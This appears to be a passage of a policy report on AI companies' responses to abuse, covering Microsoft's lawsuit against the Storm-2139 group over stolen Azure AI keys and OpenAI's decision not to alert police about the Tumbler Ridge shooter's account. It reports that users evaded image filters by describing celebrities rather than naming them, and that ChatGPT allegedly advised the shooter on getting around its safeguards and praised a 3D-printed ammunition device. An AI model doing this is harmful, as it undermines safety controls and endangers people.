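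Revoking a stolen key reveals much less to a suspect than banning the suspect's own account. Owners often replace keys they have exposed by accident, so a thief whose key stops working has little reason to suspect an investigation. Microsoft could therefore revoke each stolen key as soon as it was found and still spend five months preparing its case.

Microsoft filed its complaint in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*, Microsoft did not know who the ten defendants were and identified them by the websites, tools and stolen keys they had used. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the public release of the court papers to 10 January 2025.

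Normally anyone can read a complaint once a company files it, and the company must deliver a copy to the defendants. A judge can temporarily seal the papers to keep them out of the public record, and can issue a temporary restraining order before the defendants know about the case. To get such an order, the company must show that waiting for the defendants to respond would cause it serious and immediate harm. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted Google such an order on 30 May and extended it to 27 June.

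Microsoft needed the secrecy because a website's owners can move it within minutes of hearing about a lawsuit. The group's site had a .net address, and the company that manages all .net addresses is in Virginia, which helps explain why Microsoft sued there. The court could transfer the address without finding its owners. Microsoft then redirected the site's traffic to its own server for analysis. The judge also let Microsoft demand records from other companies earlier than usual and preserve evidence on the computers that hosted the group's tools.

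A lawsuit can't stay secret forever, because the defendants have a right to answer it. When nobody knows who they are, a judge may let the company notify them by publishing the papers online. In a later case against malware sellers, Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) told five unnamed defendants that the web notice counted as formal delivery and gave them 21 days to respond. Microsoft would eventually have had to reveal the Storm-2139 case, but it could influence when that happened and how much attention it attracted.

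Courts are also more likely to make mistakes when they hear only one side. In 2014 a judge let Microsoft take control of internet addresses belonging to Vitalwerks, a legitimate provider whose customers included some criminals. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* objected that Vitalwerks had staff and procedures for dealing with abuse but never got the chance to say so. The takeover also cut off innocent customers. *Microsoft drops lawsuit against Vitalwerks after service cuts* (Finkle, 2014) reported that Microsoft blamed a technical error and dropped its claims against the company. Seizing Storm-2139's website was less likely to harm innocent customers because, according to Microsoft, the site existed to serve the scheme.

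### What the group did when it found out

By 8.25 on the morning after the court released the papers, one of Microsoft's lawyers had received an email advising him to look for "a guy named drago". In online discussions that Microsoft was monitoring, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and what might happen to them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published on 27 February, reproduced some of these messages. Several of the emails came from people Microsoft suspected of belonging to the group, who blamed other members.

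CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quoted a message about a chat server that sold Azure access for more than $100. The sender wrote that "the old guys" Microsoft was suing sold nothing, unlike the people behind that server.

Members also published the names, personal details and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. One of them said some contact details came from court documents, which by law must include the address, email and phone number of the lawyer who signs them. Any company planning to unseal a case like this should warn its lawyers first and make sure the documents list only their office contact details.

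The screenshots Microsoft published also confirmed to the group which discussions it was reading. Microsoft apparently thought the benefits outweighed this, and says its February filing prompted more discussion and produced more evidence.

### Did publicity produce leads?

In May 2025 Microsoft said that the anonymous tips had helped its investigators name defendants. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, offers some support for this. It named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft matched the man in Iran, alias "Fiz", to one of the ten unnamed defendants in the first complaint, and did the same for people in Illinois and Austria whom it did not name. It gave no such match for the other three men, so it may not have singled them out in December. The aliases of two of those three, "Drago" and "Asakuri", appear in the messages that Microsoft's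 lawyers received.

But the published messages contain aliases and links, not the real names that Microsoft needed. Before the case became public, the court had given Microsoft permission to demand records, so it could have got the names from the companies that hosted the group's tools. The seized website may also have led it to the same people. In the amended complaint, Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for identifying the men in Iran, Illinois and Austria, and does not mention tips.

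Fiz's real name came up in the group's discussions. A poster pointed out that he had left it on two programming websites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn page. Anyone could have found this information without a lawsuit.

Almost everything known about the reaction comes from Microsoft, which chose the screenshots and had an interest in showing that its lawsuit worked. CyberScoop's account of the panic relied on the same images. Microsoft hasn't said how many tips it received or how many were false. The people who sent them had reasons to lie, since the person defending "the old guys" may have belonged to that group.

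The website's disappearance probably alarmed the group too, so publicity alone can't explain the reaction. But an unsigned email naming Drago a day after the release is hard to explain without the publicity. It seems likely that going public gave Microsoft some useful leads, and less likely that it needed them to identify the four men. Microsoft could settle much of this by saying which names it first learned from a tip.

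Whether the tactic works may also depend on the kind of group. The Chinese army hackers whom Mandiant exposed in 2013 went quiet, then came back using new servers. The members of Storm-2139, however, were loosely connected, and some were competitors. Members of such a group have little reason to protect one another, and each could hope that Microsoft would go after somebody else.

### Whom Microsoft named

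Naming a person is more serious than naming a company, as Anthropic did when it named a French advertising agency, because a person can't close down and start again under another name. Microsoft went further than the court papers required by printing a screenshot of the LinkedIn page it attributed to Fiz, which described its owner as a student. Making pornography can be severely punished in Iran. Microsoft may have strong evidence that it has the right man, but it did not publish that evidence, and no court had ruled on its claims.

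A lawsuit is in principle fairer to the accused than a threat report because they can dispute the evidence before a judge, but few people abroad will hire an American lawyer to do so. In an earlier Microsoft case, nobody filed an objection, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) ended the case with a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendants don't respond.

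People who do respond can sometimes get their names off the lawsuit. In 2011 Microsoft named defendants for the first time in a case over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. It accused Dominique Piatti and his company, then announced the following month that it had settled with them and would dismiss the claims. It later settled with a Russian programmer named in the same case, but neither settlement could undo the publicity.

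Microsoft also identified people in Illinois and Florida in the Storm-2139 case but kept their names secret, saying that naming them might interfere with criminal investigations (Claims Journal, 2025). It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again. Dropping the claims makes sense because someone facing both a lawsuit and a prosecution can use one to learn about or delay the other.

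Secrecy probably did little to stop the Illinois suspect from fleeing or deleting files. The first complaint had identified the defendants by their tools, so anyone who ran one of those tools could have recognised themselves in January. The amended complaint printed the address of a code repository that Microsoft connected with the suspect, and the address included a username. Secrecy mostly protected the suspect's reputation and any future trial, which are good enough reasons for it.

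Microsoft did not explain why the same concern didn't apply to the man in Britain, where the police could also have opened a case. It may have thought a foreign prosecution unlikely. But two of its other cases suggest that naming a suspect need not prevent a prosecution. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that worked on one of them, described a suit against Abanoub Nady, whom Microsoft accused of selling kits for stealing passwords. Microsoft announced that case in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sent Nady and others to prison in February 2026. Computer Weekly reported in September 2025 that Microsoft had named a Nigerian man as the leader of a similar business, RaccoonO365. Arrests linked to the business followed in December, but Microsoft does not say whether he was among those arrested.

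### What the customers and the people in the pictures learned

The group took keys from several American companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not name the companies, which spared them some embarrassment, since the keys it traced had been exposed on public websites. Microsoft says it helped affected customers improve their security. It usually emails customers when it confirms that their access has been misused, but it has not said when it told these customers. Some must have noticed anyway, because any of their software that used a revoked key would have stopped working.

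The group also had access to other companies' AI services. The amended complaint describes what appear to be stolen Google keys, and teiss, a security news site, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among the other apparent targets. Those companies could have revoked their customers' keys if Microsoft had told them in July 2024. Microsoft's public accounts of the case don't mention such a warning.

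The people in the pictures had to wait longer for public information. In January 2025 Microsoft described the images only as harmful and offensive. Masada did not mention celebrities or sexual images in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, written for Microsoft on the day the court released the papers. In February, seven months after finding the first stolen key, Microsoft said the images included sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent.

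Microsoft rightly withheld the celebrities' names and kept the images and prompts out of its court filings. The names would have sent people looking for the pictures, and the prompts could have helped others make more. By May, Microsoft had told "known victims" about the images and the lawsuit, but it did not say how many there were or when it contacted them.

Until 10 January, Microsoft had some reason to wait, because a celebrity's lawyer might have gone to the press and alerted the group. But victims needed the information quickly so they could ask websites to remove the pictures. Microsoft was in a good position to help, since it attaches a hidden record of origin to images from its service and used these records to trace many of the pictures. The word "known" also leaves some people out, because users sometimes got past the filters by describing a celebrity's appearance instead of giving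 a name, and not all of the images showed famous people.

### What came of the case

Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer suspects to American and foreign police, and in May that it was doing so. It has not announced any arrests. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases through June 2026, calls this case "FizzDogg" and says the seizure cut off the group's income. The entry mentions no arrest or judgment, although the entries on RaccoonO365 and Nady's kits report arrests and prison sentences. The police may still be investigating, or may have decided not to.

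Microsoft called the members' alarm evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact", but frightened people may carry on under other names. In an earlier case, Microsoft sued three people in Vietnam who had created hundreds of millions of fraudulent email accounts. The defendants violated the first court order, so Microsoft's lawyers at Cahill (2024) had to go back for a second. Microsoft still says that seizing their websites reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent. That figure is more useful than evidence of panic, and Microsoft could publish a similar one for Storm-2139 by counting the stolen keys it found before and after the seizure.

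### When a smaller company could do the same

The American computer-crime law that Microsoft used sets a low threshold for suing. A company can sue if an intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating. The expense of the lawsuit is a bigger obstacle. Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent months on this case, and a judge can require a company to put up money to compensate anyone a temporary order wrongly harms.

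A smaller company can share the work of a lawsuit with a larger one. The organisation that manages the open-source ONNX project joined Microsoft in the case against Nady because his kits misused the project's name. Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organisations share security information, worked with Microsoft on the RaccoonO365 case. An AI start-up whose keys turn up in the same scheme as Microsoft's or Google's could offer its evidence and ask to join the suit.

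Suing alone makes sense mainly when the abuse depends on something the company can't switch off itself, such as a website that sells access to its models, and an American company controls that website's address or server. If the offenders only have accounts or stolen keys, closing the accounts and revoking the keys is faster and costs almost nothing. If someone is in danger, the company should call the police first, because even a sealed lawsuit takes time to prepare. A company that hopes publicity will bring in tips needs someone to check them, or it may accuse a member of the group just because the others blamed that person first.

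## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision not to tell police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described gun violence to the chatbot over several days. Some staff wanted to tell the police, but the company decided not to. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people.

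In the scam and propaganda cases, companies could justify some delay because watching quietly might help them find more accounts. Van Rootselaar seems to have acted alone, so OpenAI had no network to uncover. It didn't tell the police because it judged that the danger didn't meet its threshold for doing so.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI told the Journal that the activity did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

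*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints that survivors of the shooting filed in September 2026. The survivors allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police Tumbler Ridge. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the investigators report to him and that Lehane had no part in the decision. No court has tested either account.

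If a dozen people disagreed about ambiguous messages and their managers sided with the doubters, OpenAI may have made an honest mistake. But the procedure was at fault if trained investigators made a recommendation and people responsible for the company's image rejected it. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a dated note of who recommended what, who decided and why, but it has not done so.

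The messages themselves would help too. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two reports by the magazine Mother Jones, based partly on unnamed sources. They say that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. The summary doesn't say which conversations OpenAI's reviewers had seen by June. Evidence that a user was making weapon parts would have been a much stronger reason to call the police than violent stories.

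### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it missed her. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company discovered the second account after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

If the name was enough to find the account in February, it is fair to ask why OpenAI had not already connected the two accounts. She may have signed up with different details, and a company can't ban everybody who shares a name with a banned user. But a person could review any new account that resembles one the company closed over violence. Accounts closed over violence must be few compared with the millions that companies close for other reasons.

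The ban also let Van Rootselaar know in June that OpenAI had noticed her, while the police, who might have acted on the company's concern, didn't learn of it until after the attack. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), most bans for violence "happen directly between OpenAI and the user".

### What changed in the letter of 26 February

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after it heard about the shooting. It also met British Columbia's government the following day and did not mention the account, according to a provincial statement reported by The Post Millennial, a conservative website. OpenAI may not yet have matched the name, or it may have wanted to tell the police first, which would be a good reason to wait before telling politicians. The public learned about the account from the Wall Street Journal on about 20 February. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then summoned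 OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa.

Two days after that meeting, O'Leary wrote to Solomon that in June OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June to police.

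The old rule works for people who state a plan. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that a former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details about her. OpenAI reported him, the police arrested him, and a court gave him eight years' probation. The rule is harder to apply to someone who writes one violent scene after another without giving a target or a deadline, because most crime novelists do the same.

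The letter relaxed what counts as evidence of an imminent risk but kept the word "imminent", which is also still in OpenAI's April statement. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so on a literal reading the danger in June was not imminent, even though OpenAI now says it would report her. A reviewer following the published wording could therefore still make the decision that OpenAI regrets. A clearer test would be whether the danger is serious enough that somebody should check on the person now, whenever an attack might happen.

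The letter also leaves it unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with experts "several months ago", so the change may have come before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had criteria that would have covered the June account but did not apply them to accounts it had already closed. Any company that loosens its criteria for telling police should recheck a year of past bans for violence. This would mean reading some private conversations again, but reviewers have already read them once.

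OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, which suggests that it had none when its staff were debating whether to call.

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort". Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, quotes his view that the companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when missing them has no apparent consequences. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the federal government on online safety, objected to ministers using the threat of a law to get voluntary improvements, and thought a law was needed to ensure companies comply.

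### The apology and the lawsuits

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot in the head and neck, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in March, in British Columbia's Supreme Court (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). Seven families, including Gebala's, sued in California at the end of April. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed the thirty September complaints. British Columbia sued in California on 21 September, alleging negligence. The province plans to spend any money it wins on the town, including a new school.

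OpenAI has asked the American court to send the cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) says that OpenAI pointed to police officers, mental health providers and school officials in Canada, whom a California court can't compel to testify. The list suggests that OpenAI will argue that other institutions also had chances to prevent the attack. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, answered that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States.

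The province alleges in its complaint that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That is true, but nobody can know whether it would have. Eight months would have been plenty of time for the police to visit, speak to the family, look for guns and involve a doctor. Canadian police can also ask a court to remove guns from someone who poses a danger, without charging them with a crime. But officers might equally have left after the teenager told them it was all fiction.

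### The dispute over the chats

OpenAI's disclosures after the attack have been slow and often reluctant. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for information about OpenAI's policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the material. OpenAI challenged the order in court.

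In the California cases, OpenAI also asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 Corley refused and ordered their release on 8 December. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. No person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, although OpenAI's request had been pending for more than a month.

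A company that cites a police investigation as its reason for silence should be able to produce a request from the police, preferably in writing. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy protects the investigation or the company. In this case, the company is defending itself against dozens of lawsuits over the same messages.

Corley let the parties withhold conversations containing practical advice on explosives and other weapons, which could help another attacker. But she refused the victims' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case. This is sensible because it lets the public see how the company's product behaved, even where that is unpleasant to read, without publishing instructions that could hurt somebody.

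### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that hold the public's messages from disclosing them. However, a company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it to do so without delay. OpenAI (2026) uses almost the same words in its policy on government requests for user data.

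The exception permits companies to disclose but doesn't require them to. A company that calls the police in good faith and turns out to be wrong doesn't break the Act. The words "without delay" probably help explain why companies ask whether a threat is imminent.

The Act defines a government body as an American one, whether federal, state or local. Read literally, the emergency exception would therefore let OpenAI send a Canadian's messages to the FBI, which could alert the RCMP, but not directly to the RCMP. OpenAI could still give the RCMP basic account details, such as a name and address, because the Act restricts those less.

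All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which is now less certain because Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI was even freer to call the police in June 2025. Her ruling concerned only whether to seal documents, and another court may decide differently.

### The therapist's duty to warn

American law sometimes requires people to break a confidence. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

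Her parents sued. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The case suggests that telling the police may not end a company's responsibility, since the police did hear about Poddar.

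Later law narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court decided that a county had not been required to warn a neighbourhood before releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child there, and who killed a five-year-old after his release. A California statute now makes therapists liable for failing to protect only when the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. They can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

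So a California therapist treating Van Rootselaar might not have had the duty unless she had threatened particular people. The families' lawyers also have to persuade a court that a chatbot company has any such duty at all. A therapist is trained, has chosen to take on the patient and has a diagnosis, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and had a few days of flagged messages. But OpenAI also employed people to assess threats, and some of them thought she was dangerous.

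Another case fits the *Tarasoff* pattern better. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says she reported a user to OpenAI. She says the company acknowledged that her complaint was "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced charges including assault with a deadly weapon. The potential victim was identifiable and had contacted the company herself, so a warning would have been simple.

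Canada's Supreme Court has taken a broader view of who can be at risk. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist working for a defence lawyer learned that the lawyer's client planned to kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The court held that confidentiality can give way when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of serious harm or death. It explained that a danger is imminent if it creates a sense of urgency, even if the harm would come some time in the future. This reading would suit AI companies because it covers an undated threat to a school.

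### What European and Canadian law requires

The European Union goes further than the United States. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly tell the police or courts when it learns of anything that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It must also pass on all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it can go to the authorities where it is based or to Europol, the EU's police agency.

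Article 18 doesn't require the danger to be imminent, and its threshold of suspicion is much lower than credible planning. The article doesn't specify whose suspicion counts. If five of twelve reviewers suspect a coming attack and their manager disagrees, the company arguably already has a suspicion that it must report. A regulator could usefully clarify this, as well as the unsettled question of whether chatbots count as hosting services. The Act also gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals, so the duty covers only what a company comes across.

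Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. That requirement is alarming when the person may be planning a shooting. A separate provision, which has no notice rule, lets a company volunteer information to the authorities if it has reasonable grounds to believe that somebody is about to break the law. That provision better suits a company that wants to alert the RCMP without notifying the person.

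Neither provision requires a company to report. Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that Sharma asked the federal government in September to change the criminal law to make AI accountable. In February, federal ministers were drafting bills on privacy and online harms but had not decided whether to include chatbots.

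### The case against a low threshold

OpenAI has argued against reporting too many people to the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims, quotes OpenAI's statement to the Globe and Mail that a young person could suffer "distress" if officers arrived unannounced. That argument sounds weak after eight deaths, but there are stronger versions of it.

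Futurism collected some of the objections when it covered the anger at OpenAI for reporting users to the police at all. Many readers pointed out that armed officers with little training in calming people down can make a mental health crisis worse. Futurism noted that police had killed a man who was in such a crisis after heavy chatbot use. It also raised the risk of "swatting", in which somebody impersonates an enemy and makes threats to get armed police sent to the enemy's home. This is easy to do through an AI company, which often knows its users only by an email address. Michelle Martin, a labour researcher at Harvard Law School, mocked the idea of responding to deaths with more surveillance.

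The benefit of referring more accounts to the police depends heavily on what happens after a referral. To use invented numbers, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten of those users will go on to attack somebody. A strict rule that refers 100 accounts might include four of the ten, while a looser rule that refers 2,000 might include eight. The looser rule finds four more future attackers but requires 1,900 more referrals, or 475 for each additional attacker. If the police stop half of the attackers referred to them, the looser rule prevents two more attacks.

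Now suppose police visit everyone, and one visit in 1,000 ends with officers killing or badly injuring someone. The extra visits would harm about two people. An attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge kills several, so the looser rule might still save lives overall, but police would have gone to the doors of 1,896 harmless people because of something they typed. If officers first checked whether each person had access to guns or a history of threats, and visited only one in ten, the expected number of people harmed by visits would fall by about 90%. They would probably miss some attackers, but fewer than if they chose whom to visit at random.

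A company can reasonably refer more people to the police if it knows they will check quietly before they act. It can help the police by stating how sure it is of the user's identity, whether the messages might be fiction and whether the person seems to be in distress. It should also say which facts it has left out.

The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. People tell chatbots things they would tell no one else, including violent thoughts that frighten them and that they will never act on. If they expect to be reported to the police, some will stop confiding in them, and the company will lose its chance to steer them towards help. Reviewers must also read many innocent conversations to find a dangerous one, whatever the threshold for calling the police. Lowering the threshold would send more of what they read to the state.

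OpenAI has some options short of contacting the police. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress, and in April it said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact. These tools are good for users who may harm themselves. They are riskier when a user may harm others, because the person alerted may be a target, as Van Rootselaar's family were when they became her first victims.

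Outsiders cannot weigh these arguments properly without figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous half-year. OpenAI disclosed data in one of those ten cases. These figures cover only cases in which officials approached the company. The page does not give the number of people OpenAI reported on its own initiative over violence, although it does give an exact number of child safety reports for the same six months, 126,597.

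A useful report would give the number of referrals, how many the police considered serious, how many concerned the wrong person and how many led to charges or medical help. The police would have to supply some of these numbers, and small countries might need to round them to protect individuals. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. Publishing the numbers would take little effort and partly address his concern.

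### What carries over to fraud

Much of the procedure would work for scams too. A company needs a named person who decides, a record of the reasons, and police contacts in place before it has an urgent case. It should also accept incomplete evidence, because a scammer may never mention a victim's full name or admit to stealing, just as Van Rootselaar may never have named a date.

The emergency exception mostly does not apply to fraud, because it covers death and serious injury but not the loss of savings. Some fraud cases do involve danger to life. The workers who seemed to be trying to escape from a compound in Poipet would probably qualify, and so might a victim who talks about suicide after losing everything. Fraud investigators should look for such signs early, because a company that finds them can send messages to the American authorities at once.

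When only money is at stake, the Stored Communications Act makes it easier for a company to warn some private parties than to report to the police. The company can give account details, though not the messages themselves, to anyone outside government, including a bank or a messaging service. To give the same details to the police, it needs a legal demand or one of the Act's exceptions. This favours the signal sharing that already happens in scam cases, at least until the courts decide whether the Act covers chatbots.

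The threshold for telling someone can be lower in fraud, partly because the evidence is usually better. A scam network leaves dozens of similar conversations and sometimes a ledger of victims, while a possible attacker may leave only ambiguous words. A false alarm also does less damage. A bank that wrongly delays a payment annoys its customer, but a mistaken report of a planned attack can send armed police to someone's home.

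A scam network robs people every day, so a company can also weigh the harm of a week's delay against what it expects to learn, and it gets another chance to act if it misjudges. With a planned shooting, a week of watching one user reveals little beyond what that user chooses to type, and a mistake can't be undone. A company unsure about violence should therefore ask the police or an outside threat assessor quickly. It can withhold the user's name at first if it is worried about privacy.

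Of the measures used against scams, warning victims is the least applicable here. Scam victims are numerous, and a bank or messaging service can often find and warn them individually. OpenAI could not have warned the school in Tumbler Ridge without knowing it was a target, and a general warning to the town would have caused panic and perhaps exposed a teenager who had not yet done anything. Only the police, with doctors or the family, could have looked into the case discreetly.

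Rechecking old cases may be even more useful for fraud than for violence. When a company finds a new way to reach victims, such as an agreement with a messaging service, its closed cases may include people who are still losing money to the same gang through another account.
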